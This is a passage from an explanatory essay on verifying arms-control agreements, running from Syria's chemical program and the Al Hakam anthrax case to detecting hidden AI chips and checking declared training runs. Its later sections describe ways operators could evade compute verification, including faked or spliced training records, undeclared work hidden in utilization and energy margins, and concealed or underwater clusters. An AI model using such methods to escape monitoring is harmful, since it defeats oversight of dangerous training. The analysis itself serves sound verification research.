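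Syria was the most obvious candidate. It joined the convention in 2013, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and let international teams remove and destroy them. Inspectors then spent years trying to resolve gaps in the declaration, and the OPCW found that Syrian forces had used sarin and chlorine again. In 2021 the member states suspended some of Syria's rights, as Wasil and colleagues describe. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the chemical program, compared with the 27 that Assad's government had declared.

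Verification worked much better where states had declared their weapons. Inspectors watched the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all, which was complete by July 2023. As with Iraq's reactor fuel, they could do this reliably because they knew what was supposed to be there.

### Seventeen missing tonnes at Al Hakam

Living material is much harder to account for. One gram of bacteria grows to a tonne in 20 doublings, since 2^20 is about a million. With enough food and a doubling time of 30 minutes, this would take ten hours. Counting the bacteria in a plant's freezer is therefore almost useless. The steam that sterilizes a fermenter between batches of vaccine would also remove much of the evidence that it had been used to grow anthrax.

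UN inspectors in Iraq found something else to count. Bacteria need food, which laboratories buy as a powder called growth medium. Iraq had declared Al Hakam, an isolated site in the desert southwest of Baghdad, as a factory for animal feed and later also for biological pesticide. Inspectors first went there in 1991. They were suspicious of its security and its widely spaced buildings, but they could not prove that it had made weapons. By early 1995 they had worked through the imports:

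1. **What did Iraq buy?** Foreign suppliers' records showed that a government purchasing office had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988. Iraq said that this was for hospitals, which use it to identify infections.
2. **How much could the hospitals use?** Iraq's own figures put their consumption below 200 kilograms a year. At that rate 39 tonnes would have lasted at least 195 years, and the powder keeps for only a few.
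3. **Did the packaging fit?** Hospitals normally buy jars of a kilogram or less, since the powder spoils after opening. These shipments came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms.
4. **How much was left?** Inspectors could account for about 22 tonnes. Some 17 tonnes were missing. Iraq said it had sent them to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed them after the 1991 war.
5. **Could the declared factory have used it?** Animal feed has to be cheap, and a feed producer would have no reason to use expensive hospital-grade medium.
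6. **What could the missing powder make?** At a typical 30 grams per liter, 17 tonnes is enough for more than 560,000 liters of bacterial culture.

Together these steps left Iraq without a believable civilian explanation, though none of them proved that it had made a weapon. On July 1, 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam. It still denied putting them into weapons until August, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had supervised the program, defected to Jordan. Iraq then declared that it had made 8,500 liters of concentrated anthrax and 19,000 liters of concentrated botulinum toxin, and had filled bombs and missile warheads with them. Inspectors supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

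This is the best example of inspectors catching a biological program through its purchases, but it depended on unusual conditions. The Security Council had given the inspectors nearly unlimited access, and Iraq wanted sanctions lifted. Foreign companies held the purchase records, so Iraq could not alter them. Even then, Iraq did not admit to the program until almost four years after the first visit.

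Iraq's civilian demand was also tiny. If its hospitals used 0.2 tonnes a year and the records were uncertain by 10 percent, the test used above for plutonium could detect a diversion of about 66 kilograms. The missing 17 tonnes of powder were more than 250 times that. In a country whose industry used 1,000 tonnes a year, with equally uncertain records, the test could only detect diversions of about 330 tonnes or more, so 17 tonnes would go unnoticed. The method is therefore weakest in the countries with the largest biotechnology industries. It also left the inspectors in Iraq with a remainder they could never fully explain, which added to the suspicions of 2002 and 2003.

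### Visits without an agreed standard

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried visiting each other's sites. A Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 had described a huge weapons program hidden inside a civilian organization called Biopreparat. American and British experts toured four of its sites in January 1991. They saw far more capacity than a vaccine program needed and equipment for testing aerosols, and did not believe their hosts' explanations.

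A Soviet team that included Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, visited American sites that December. He later wrote that he saw no sign of an active American program, but that officials in Moscow wanted the team to report one. He moved to the United States in 1992 and described the Soviet program in detail.

Russia acknowledged the old program that year and agreed with the two other governments on further visits. Western teams went to more Russian civilian sites in 1993 and 1994. Russian teams went to drug company plants in the United States and Britain, including a Pfizer plant in Indiana. The American government had built that plant during the Second World War to make anthrax bombs, and Pfizer had used it for antibiotics. The Russian visitors could cite this history as grounds for suspicion, although much of the world's fermentation capacity could raise similar suspicions. Russia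 never opened its military biological laboratories, and the visits ended in the mid-1990s.

The visitors could see tanks and filters, but the three governments had never agreed on how much capacity was too much or what evidence would clear a plant. Each side could therefore keep the opinion it held before the visits. The visits still helped test defectors' claims, since a team that knows what to ask for can notice when its hosts avoid the question.

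The convention's members meanwhile negotiated a protocol that would have created an inspectorate. States would have declared their biodefense programs, high-security laboratories and certain production plants. Inspectors would have made routine visits to declared sites and investigated suspicions. The chairman had a complete draft by the spring of 2001, but the United States rejected it in July. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put biodefense work and company secrets at risk. Wasil and colleagues also cite the protection of proprietary information as a reason for the rejection.

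The two objections are hard to meet together, because visits limited enough to protect a drug company's process would probably miss a careful cheat, and visits thorough enough to catch one would reveal more of the process. But the American argument set a high standard for the draft. Routine visits would still have given governments a record of what normal plants look like, and Al Hakam shows that an odd detail can matter years later. The other members did not go ahead without the United States.

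They returned to the subject in December 2022 by setting up a working group on strengthening the convention, with compliance and verification among its topics. The group hoped to finish by the end of 2025 but ended that year's sessions without agreeing on a package. Its mandate runs until the next review conference, due by 2027. Any decision needs consensus, so a single government can block it.

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention and pioneer an AI system for verifying it. This was a notable change, since the United States had stopped the protocol. In the speech, Trump did not explain what data the system would use, who would run it or what would happen after an alert.

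Such a system could do some of the work done at Al Hakam. It could compare every country's trade records with the size of its hospitals and drug industry each month, instead of doing so for one country over four years. It could also search scientific papers and satellite images for activity that a state hadn't declared. But the convention doesn't require states to hand over sales records or open their plants, so nobody would have the right to check what the system flagged. A government accused on the basis of software that another government had trained would also want to see how the software reached its result, and revealing this could show cheats what to avoid.

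### Chips, weights and the contents of a data center

Across these cases, inspection worked best where inspectors could count a scarce input or find a lasting trace. The cases are few, and several of the successes also needed a defector or a military defeat, but the pattern is still useful to test on AI.

| Site | What inspectors can count | What remains afterwards | Where a cheat would hide |
|---|---|---|---|
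| Nuclear plant | Uranium and plutonium | Particles, for years | An undeclared plant |
| Chemical plant | Listed chemicals | Residues, sometimes for years | An unvisited plant, or a chemical on no list |
| Biological plant | Fermenters, growth medium | Little, after careful cleaning | Ordinary production |
| Data center | AI chips | Logs and files, if the operator keeps them | Ordinary computing, or copies elsewhere |

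AI chips are separate objects, like reactor fuel assemblies, so a careful count of them has none of the measurement error that comes with plutonium. Only a few companies can make the best chips, and the buyer doesn't control those companies' sales records, just as Iraq didn't control its suppliers' records. Baker estimates that inspecting data centers would cost roughly the same as nuclear inspections or less, if the rules cover only the large-scale work done there. He also points out that the strongest nuclear inspections all grew out of weaker ones. An early count of chips could therefore be useful even if it left gaps.

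The large number of chips makes them hard to account for. If the records were wrong for one in a thousand of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips, 20,000 would be missing, twice as many as the training run described at the start used. Inspecting them would therefore be more like inspecting a country with a large drug industry than like inspecting Iraq. Inspectors would also have to count continuously, because a year without access, as in Iran, would leave them unsure of both the old chips and the new ones.

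A forbidden training run leaves no lasting mark on a chip, whereas a centrifuge that has enriched uranium stays contaminated. The operator can also erase the chip's memory. An inspector who arrives after the run therefore has to rely on records, preferably ones held by someone other than the operator, such as the electricity company's meter readings.

Model weights are easy to copy, which makes them more like a vial of bacteria than a missile. Under the START I treaty, American and Soviet inspectors kept a permanent watch at certain missile plants and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Forbidden weights, however, could leave a data center through a cable or in someone's pocket. Producing an arsenal from a vial of bacteria takes growth medium and fermenters, and running copied weights similarly takes chips. A state that wanted to run millions of copies of a large model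 would need a great many chips, so counting them could limit that kind of use even after the weights had left the data center. It would not limit the use of a dangerous model small enough to run on a few machines.

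## Searching for undeclared AI chips in ordinary buildings

A count of the chips in declared data centers misses any that are running elsewhere. A small group of AI chips needs only power, cooling and a network connection, which many commercial buildings can supply. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten) divides enforcement of an AI agreement into three jobs for governments: keeping new chips from reaching unmonitored owners (acquisition), finding the unmonitored chips that already exist (detection), and making sure that monitored chips are not used for anything forbidden (escape).

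Detection of undeclared chips is expected to fail before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of declared ones. As training methods improve, a breach takes fewer chips, and a small hidden site is much harder to find than a large one. Tracking and monitoring are little affected because they deal with each chip individually. If governments controlled the acquisition of new chips perfectly, they would have to search only once, at the start of the agreement, for chips that manufacturers had already sold.

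### Following chips from the factory

Few companies can make AI chips, so new chips are relatively easy to track. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could follow every new AI chip through this supply chain, and could stop production if tracking failed.

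Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures for chips already in use from Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to an owner. Epoch AI's estimate, mentioned earlier, that it had located the facilities for 15 percent of them is out of date. It comes from November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* listed 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. By the end of March 2026, Epoch AI had located 5.2 million of 20.2 million, or 26 percent, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore seem to have combined an old share with a newer total.

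Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the share at 46 percent on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 79 percent. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and often misses those below 100 megawatts, which can still hold tens of thousands of chips.

Sales records cover more chips than maps do, because a few companies buy most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the tracked computing power at the end of 2025. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers for somebody else.

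Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of the records, and use this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Chip counts are hardly precise enough to support that limit. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted about 1 million H100-equivalents twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other", according to its *Changelog*.

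### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smuggling shows how well records track chips when buyers want to avoid being recorded. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI computing power there. The 90 percent confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

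Epoch AI based this number on two estimates. One, based on chips that had disappeared from legal supply chains, gave about 530,000. The other, based on the number of dealers in China and their typical sales, gave about 700,000. Prosecutors and journalists had publicly alleged the diversion of only about 300,000 chips, so the estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of smuggling becomes public, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for a range of 10 to 80 percent.

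Two cases account for most of the alleged total:

- **Supermicro.** American prosecutors accuse employees of this server maker of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment says explicitly that $510 million worth arrived.
- **Megaspeed.** This Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own checks of its sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The missing 50,000 resemble the "material unaccounted for" at a nuclear plant. The shortfall is a reason to investigate but doesn't show where the chips went.

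Customs data offer another check, since two countries' records of the same trade should roughly match. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the gap, though customs services also sometimes classify the same goods differently.

Individual documents show actual buyers and routes, but they cover only a tiny part of the estimated trade. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months.

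Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", arguing that servers weighing nearly two tons were easy to track. Quartz reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US Commerce Department official, contradicted him.

Chips are harder to track under these controls than they would be under a treaty, because selling restricted chips is legal inside China. If China joined an agreement, its own police and customs could help track new chips. But the smuggled chips would already be in the country, with no reliable list of who has them. China would have to find and declare them, and other governments would want a way to check that it had.

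### Satellite and thermal images

A data center is recognizable from above mainly by its cooling equipment. Epoch AI's analysts look for large fans alongside rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, then estimate the site's power from the number and size of the fans. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts at first mistook condensers for cooling towers, and their model gave an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts.

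The signs disappear as a site gets smaller, according to Koopmanschap and Barten:

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an analyst could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building of 2,000 square meters |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-meter container |

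Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. This conclusion relies on one image classifier, which recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. But Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if its owner is hiding it.

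Thermal images help a little. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal drone images to tell whether a known site is running. But drones need permission to fly over a site, and heat alone doesn't show what produced it.

Satellites are also better at confirming a lead than at searching a whole country. Epoch AI's analysts found a group of Amazon buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, only after a newspaper reported that Amazon was building there. They then looked for freshly cleared land and roofs they recognized. If an owner moved chips into an existing warehouse, there would be no freshly cleared land to look for.

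### Data centers under the sea

A submerged data center would be invisible to an ordinary satellite camera, and seawater would cool it. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered whether a state could hide a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents this way. The run would need 150 to 200 megawatts, spread over about 75 to 100 sealed capsules. For comparison, the capsule Microsoft tested off Orkney from 2018 to 2020 used 0.24 megawatts and contained no AI chips.

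Once such a cluster was running, it would be hard to detect:

- **Heat.** In open coastal water, even a moderate current would keep the warming at the surface below about 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. In a lake or a sheltered bay the water could warm by 0.7 to 2.4°C, which a satellite might notice.
- **Sound.** Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz. An underwater microphone would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometers, which usually means inside the suspected state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum.

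Construction would be easier to notice. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay power cables this large. Other countries can track these ships with radar satellites and the position signals that commercial vessels transmit. They can also watch the few dozen shipyards able to build the capsules. These methods work only if someone is watching during construction, so a cluster finished before the agreement began might escape detection.

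Repairs are the biggest obstacle to hiding AI chips in underwater capsules. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have one every half hour. Technicians on land can clean a cable or replace a part, but with current underwater designs a crew has to lift the whole capsule. Teague and colleagues conclude that a rich state could run such a site by installing many spare parts and accepting delays, but that it could hide the chips much more easily underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building.

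### Sixteen chips on an electricity meter

It is easier to hide chips from a satellite than to hide their electricity use from the power company. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) studied how small a site American grid data could reveal. The smallest site has 16 H100s, the largest group that the MIRI draft treaty would leave unregistered.

Each AI chip uses about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server, so a site with 16 chips uses about 16 kilowatts. Cooling adds about 60 percent, bringing the total to roughly 26 kilowatts. An average American home uses 1.2 kilowatts, so the site needs as much power as about 20 homes. That would be conspicuous on a residential meter but less unusual for a business. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States, or 16 percent, average more than 25 kilowatts.

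Looking at when a building uses power narrows the search. Most businesses use far more power by day than by night, so their average load is about half their peak. A training site runs around the clock, so its average is close to its peak. Parshall looked for buildings whose average load was more than 90 percent of the peak in a typical month. Of 796 metered buildings averaging at least 50 kilowatts, six (0.8 percent) qualified. In a computer model of American commercial buildings, almost none did.

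This is a strong filter, but the evidence for it is limited. Most of the metered buildings belonged to universities and public bodies, and a 16-chip site on its own meter would use less than the 50-kilowatt minimum. If 0.8 percent of all 943,000 buildings were that steady, inspectors would have about 7,000 to check. Many would be steady for innocent reasons. Koopmanschap and Barten mention refrigerated buildings and telephone exchanges.

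Power companies can also look for when a site switches on. Parshall took power logs from real AI training jobs, scaled them up to a 16-chip site and added them to recordings from the California Institute of Technology. A detector found at least 98 percent of the switch-ons at one building's main meter. At the meter for the whole campus, it did no better than chance at finding a site that drew evenly on all three supply wires. False alarms are another problem, since one a day on each of the 200,000 local supply lines in the United States would total 6 million a month.

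### The search for stolen power in British Columbia

Utilities have looked for hidden loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates from police records that the lights at each site used 20 to 32 kilowatts, which implies 3,000 to 4,800 sites, or fewer if cooling and ventilation used much of the power. BC Hydro, the provincial utility, installed smart meters and collected data from about 9,100 points on its network. Analysts compared the power entering each line with what customers' meters recorded, and investigators then looked for the missing power. The utility says its smart-meter program reduced theft by more than 80 percent.

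This precedent is encouraging but weaker than it first appears. Theft had been falling since 2012, and the line-by-line comparison began only in 2015, so most of the decline was due to the smart meters and earlier analysis. The comparison also finds only power that nobody pays for. If an AI site pays its bill, its use appears in both totals and cancels out. These details come from Parshall's appendices, which Parshall says are AI-generated.

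If a site pays for its electricity, its meter still records how much it uses, but someone has to check the readings. Sacramento's utility searched for cannabis growers this way and gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what 16 AI chips would use. It now faces a lawsuit over the practice. Most utilities have no reason to report a business that uses a lot of power and pays for it, so a regulator would have to require them to search.

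Hidden chips are hardest to find behind a larger customer's meter, which records both loads together. Parshall assumes that this host customer must use at least five times as much power as the chips, because a smaller customer's bill would rise noticeably. A host for 16 chips would have to average at least about 128 kilowatts, and roughly 235,000 American sites use that much. In Parshall's analysis, meter data can't narrow the list any further.

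### Informants

A hidden site needs people, any of whom could reveal it. Small sites have fewer staff and attract less attention, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, but dividing a training run among them increases the number of people who know about it. A run of 10^26 FLOP, about three times the size of the example at the start, would take roughly 130 sites with 16 chips each if it had to finish in two years, and each site would need a willing host. Parshall expects each site to need about one hands-on repair a year, enough to keep one or two technicians busy across all the sites. Electricians and internet providers might also notice the equipment.

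Electricity theft gives some idea of how useful informants are. In 2013, British suppliers got 24 percent of their leads from tip-offs, the police and similar sources, and only 8 percent from data analysis. Most of the rest came from people who read or maintain meters. In Spain, the utility Endesa found fraud in about 20 percent of the inspections that followed citizens' tips in 2024, only slightly more than the 17 percent for all its inspections. A neighbor is also less likely to recognize AI chips than a cannabis farm.

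### How many buildings to visit

If there are no leads, inspectors can visit possible hosts at random. By the sampling rule given earlier, a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 130 hidden sites requires visiting this share of the hosts:

1 − 0.05^(1/130) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percent.

With 235,000 possible hosts, that is about 5,350 visits over two years, or about 2,700 a year. OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, makes about 30,000 inspections a year. Parshall chose two years because, under a treaty that slowed AI progress, a longer training run would be overtaken by one started later with better chips and methods.

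The table gives Parshall's results for three sizes of training run, if the hidden sites aren't short of memory:

| Training run | 16 chips per site | 128 chips per site | 2,048 chips per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 sites, 24,112 visits a year | 2 sites, 8,239 visits | 1 site, 329 visits |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 sites, 2,649 visits | 18 sites, 1,627 visits | 1 site, 329 visits |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 sites, 267 visits | 174 sites, 181 visits | 12 sites, 77 visits |

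A larger training run is easier to catch because it needs more sites. Larger sites are also harder to hide, because fewer electricity customers use that much power. Parshall estimates that fewer than a thousand American sites could hide 2,048 chips, and only about fifty could hide 20,000. Those fifty are refineries, steel mills, chemical works and similar plants, and inspectors could visit them all.

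The counts in the table are probably too low, for several reasons:

- **Unknown size.** They assume that inspectors know how many chips each site has. If they don't, catching a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 6,748 visits a year.
- **Missed chips.** They assume that inspectors always recognize the chips when they visit the right building. If they succeed only half the time, 2,649 visits become 5,297.
- **Missed hosts.** They assume that meter data always expose a hidden site in a building too small to be a good host. In Parshall's test, a simple check for a lasting rise in monthly use missed 17 to 26 percent of such sites. Adding these buildings to the random visits nearly doubles the number, so with missed chips as well it comes to about 10,000 a year.
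- **False alarms.** The same check flagged 17 of 804 ordinary meters that had no hidden chips. At that rate, about a million American customers of the relevant size would produce some 20,000 false alarms, and the table includes no visits to check them.

Even with these corrections, the work would be comparable to what OSHA already does. The inspections might also deter operators without catching many. By Parshall's reasoning, a 95 percent chance of being caught deters anyone who values the finished model at less than 19 times the penalty. An operator who expects the model to bring a decisive military lead would be harder to deter.

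### Intractable or expensive?

Koopmanschap and Barten call detecting small sites intractable, while Parshall calls it "tractable if not perfect". Part of the disagreement is factual. Koopmanschap and Barten write that a 100-kilowatt site would be lost among millions of mid-sized commercial customers. Parshall's data suggest this is too pessimistic, since fewer than a million American commercial buildings draw even 25 kilowatts on average.

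They also define success differently. Koopmanschap and Barten require that no hidden site above the limit remains, while Parshall requires only that inspectors find one site belonging to each forbidden run. In the example with 130 sites, inspectors would find about three on average. One discovery might be enough if the host talks or investigators can trace the network connection to other sites. Otherwise the training could continue with slightly fewer chips.

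Which conclusion applies depends mostly on these conditions:

| Condition | If it is met | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| The grid data are complete and honest | Analysts can rule out most buildings | A government that owns the hidden sites can alter the records |
| Inspectors can see meter data and enter businesses | They can follow up alarms and visit hosts at random | Satellites, sales records and informants have to do most of the work |
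| Hidden sites buy their power from the grid | A steady load shows on some meter | A site with its own generator doesn't appear in the data |
| Willing hosts are hard to find | Each additional site increases the risk of exposure | A state can use its own buildings and staff |

All four are plausible when a government searches its own territory for a private company that is breaking the rules. American law also gives businesses less protection than homes from such searches. The first and last are least plausible when a foreign government suspects the state itself, which is often what matters most in arms control. Parshall assumes trustworthy domestic data and leaves off-grid power for later work. Koopmanschap and Barten don't work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A foreign verifier would need meters it could trust and a right to visit ordinary businesses,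 which is much more than access to a list of declared data centers.

The size of the forbidden run matters just as much. The smallest run in Parshall's table is 10^25 FLOP, but the MIRI draft would ban training above 10^24. On Parshall's assumptions about chip speed, two sites with 16 chips each could pass that limit within two years. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, inspectors would have to visit 78 percent of the possible hosts, or about 91,000 a year, three times as many as OSHA inspects. Random visits would be impractical for a limit that low even if all four conditions were met, and a verifier would have to rely on knowing where the chips went when they were sold.

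## Checking that a declared data center does only what was declared

Even with a complete list of chips, a verifier would not know what the chips are doing. Suppose an operator declares that 10,000 H100s in one building spent 30 days training a model for drug research. Baker and colleagues consider several ways in which such a declaration could hide a violation:

- **The work was not done as described.** The operator trained something else and handed over records of a run that never took place.
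- **The work was done as described but broke the rules.** The training data included forbidden biological sequences, for example, or the finished model is more dangerous than the agreement allows.
- **The chips also did other work.** The declared run took 25 days, and the operator used the other five for something else.

A cheater needs to get past only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. The checks also depend on each other. For example, a safety test on a model is of little use unless the verifier knows that the operator handed over the model the chips actually produced.

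### Six kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organization RAND, interviewed 18 experts and looked for evidence that could support all of these checks. They propose six "layers", each meant to be enough by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | What the verifier would get | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed logs of the code and data each chip ran | A flaw or a back door in the chip |
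| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips or servers | Encryption, or traffic that avoids the tap |
| Power meters and other sensors | The chips' total activity and its rhythm, combined with reruns of declared work | Disguised work, or work smaller than the margin of error |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff who know of a violation | A small, loyal and closely watched team |
| Interviews | Answers that contradict the declaration or each other | Staff who lie convincingly |
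| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, hacked files, agents' reports | Good counterintelligence |

Security features in the chips would give the most detail about a data center's work, because they record it from the inside. But their security record is poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in similar technologies made by itself and a competitor. Manufacturers usually can't repair flaws in a finished chip's circuits, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A verifier may also distrust the company that designed the chips, especially in an agreement between the United States and China.

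A network tap between neighboring chips would require redesigned hardware, because the chips exchange data at around a terabyte per second over proprietary links. Links between servers are slower and easier to tap, but they carry less of the traffic. A tap in either place would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it could keep only samples. Nobody has yet worked out how to show from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

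The other three layers rely on people. Developers publicly credited 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, and any of them might notice a false declaration. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators regularly send relevant staff to an office the verifier controls. If every visit lasts the same time, the employer can't tell who reported something. The staff could also read their employer's declarations about their work and say whether they are true. But a violation may need far fewer people than a flagship model does, and the number will fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

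Baker and colleagues judged in July 2025 that governments could use the verification layers that rely on people at short notice, though how reliable these are is unclear. They wrote that the technical layers "will likely be circumventable until there is substantial progress" in research and infrastructure. They could outline a plausible defense against every trick they thought of, but engineers had not yet built or stress-tested many of the devices. Part of this was still true in November 2026. Kimpson, Baker and Graham wrote in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that the tamper-resistant, certified monitoring software that chip-based methods need did not yet exist.

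### Rerunning a sample of the work

A verifier can check a declared training run without repeating all of it:

1. **Record.** During training, the operator regularly saves the model's weights. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint. The operator also keeps the code, data and random numbers used between checkpoints.
2. **Commit.** The operator computes a hash of each record, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the record changes, and gives the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the records but can no longer alter them unnoticed.
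3. **Choose.** The verifier then picks some of the intervals between checkpoints at random.
4. **Rerun.** The operator loads the records for those intervals onto a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have inspected and guard together. The cluster starts from one checkpoint and repeats the training up to the next.
5. **Compare.** The interval passes if the new weights are close enough to the recorded ones.

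Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the operator has faked 100 of them. Rerunning 30 random intervals, or 3 percent of the work, gives a 95 percent chance of catching the operator, by the sampling rule given earlier.

But an operator could join the first half of one real run to the second half of another. Only one interval would be false, and 30 reruns would have only a 3 percent chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend also checking every interval with a test that takes little computation, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

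A match also doesn't prove that the operator trained the model this way. A cheat might have made up data that leads from one invented checkpoint to the next. To guard against this, the verifier can require random starting weights and a random data order, then test whether each checkpoint has memorized the data it was just trained on. The few experiments so far support these defenses. A cheat could also submit a "training" program that copies finished weights out of the data file. A rerun of that program would match perfectly, so the verifier must also examine the code. These defenses are rules of thumb, and someone may find an attack that gets around them.

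A rerun of an honestly declared training run rarely matches the original exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of the steps affects the rounding. In a common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. If the computer subtracts before adding the 1, the answer is 1. AI chips split long sums into pieces and may add them in a different order each time, so two runs of the same program can end with slightly different weights.

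The verifier therefore has to set a tolerance loose enough to avoid accusing honest operators but strict enough to keep a cheat from passing off altered work. In the training experiments that Baker and colleagues cite, random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

For inference, they think an exact match is feasible if the operator records all random numbers, reruns whole batches of requests together and uses whole-number arithmetic. Google trained its first Gemini model on a system that always gives the same result, but operators using chips like the H100 can gain speed by giving up this repeatability. Choosing chips for the trusted cluster is also awkward, because chips of the same type as the operator's may share a hidden back door, while a different type would increase the rounding differences.

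### Accounting for all the computation

Reruns can confirm every declared job and still miss an undeclared one, so the verifier also has to compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. If 10,000 H100s, rated at 989 trillion operations a second each, run for 30 days (2.592 million seconds) at 40 percent of that speed, they perform

10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

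The number of chips and the number of days are easy to check, but the 40 percent, called utilization, is not. If the operator can actually reach 45 percent, it can finish the declared work in under 27 days and use the remaining three for something else. The extra five percentage points amount to 1.3 × 10^24 undeclared FLOP. Estimating utilization to within five points would be quite good, since it can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent depending on the work, the hardware and the programming.

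By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). The undeclared 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore be enough to train a model with 70 billion weights on about 3 trillion tokens. It would also exceed the 10^24 FLOP at which the MIRI draft treaty would ban training. The draft assumes that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. If so, 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 would achieve what took about 3.5 × 10^25 in late 2023. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. An operator could therefore hide the training of a model of roughly GPT-4's ability within the margin of error, though not one that could compete with the best models of late 2026. Over a year, the same error would add up to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

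A power meter seems to offer a way around the problem, because every operation uses energy. But the energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the chip stores them, and its voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson and colleagues derive a limit on how much work can hide behind a given energy reading:

hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + E] / r_hidden.

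Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation could plausibly use, r_hidden is the least a hidden operation could use, and E is the uncertainty about energy used for other things, such as idle chips and cooling. Suppose a declared operation could use between 0.8 and 1.0 units of energy, a hidden one uses 0.5, and E is zero. The operator can then run each declared operation on 0.8 units and use the 0.2 units saved to run 0.4 hidden operations. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

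In measurements on Nvidia's older A100 chips, the verifier could not, in the worst case, rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a simpler format that runs faster. An operator using a deliberately deceptive schedule could hide at least 41 percent. If the 41 percent figure also applied to the 10,000 H100s, whose full capacity over 30 days is 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the operator could hide about as much work as it had declared.

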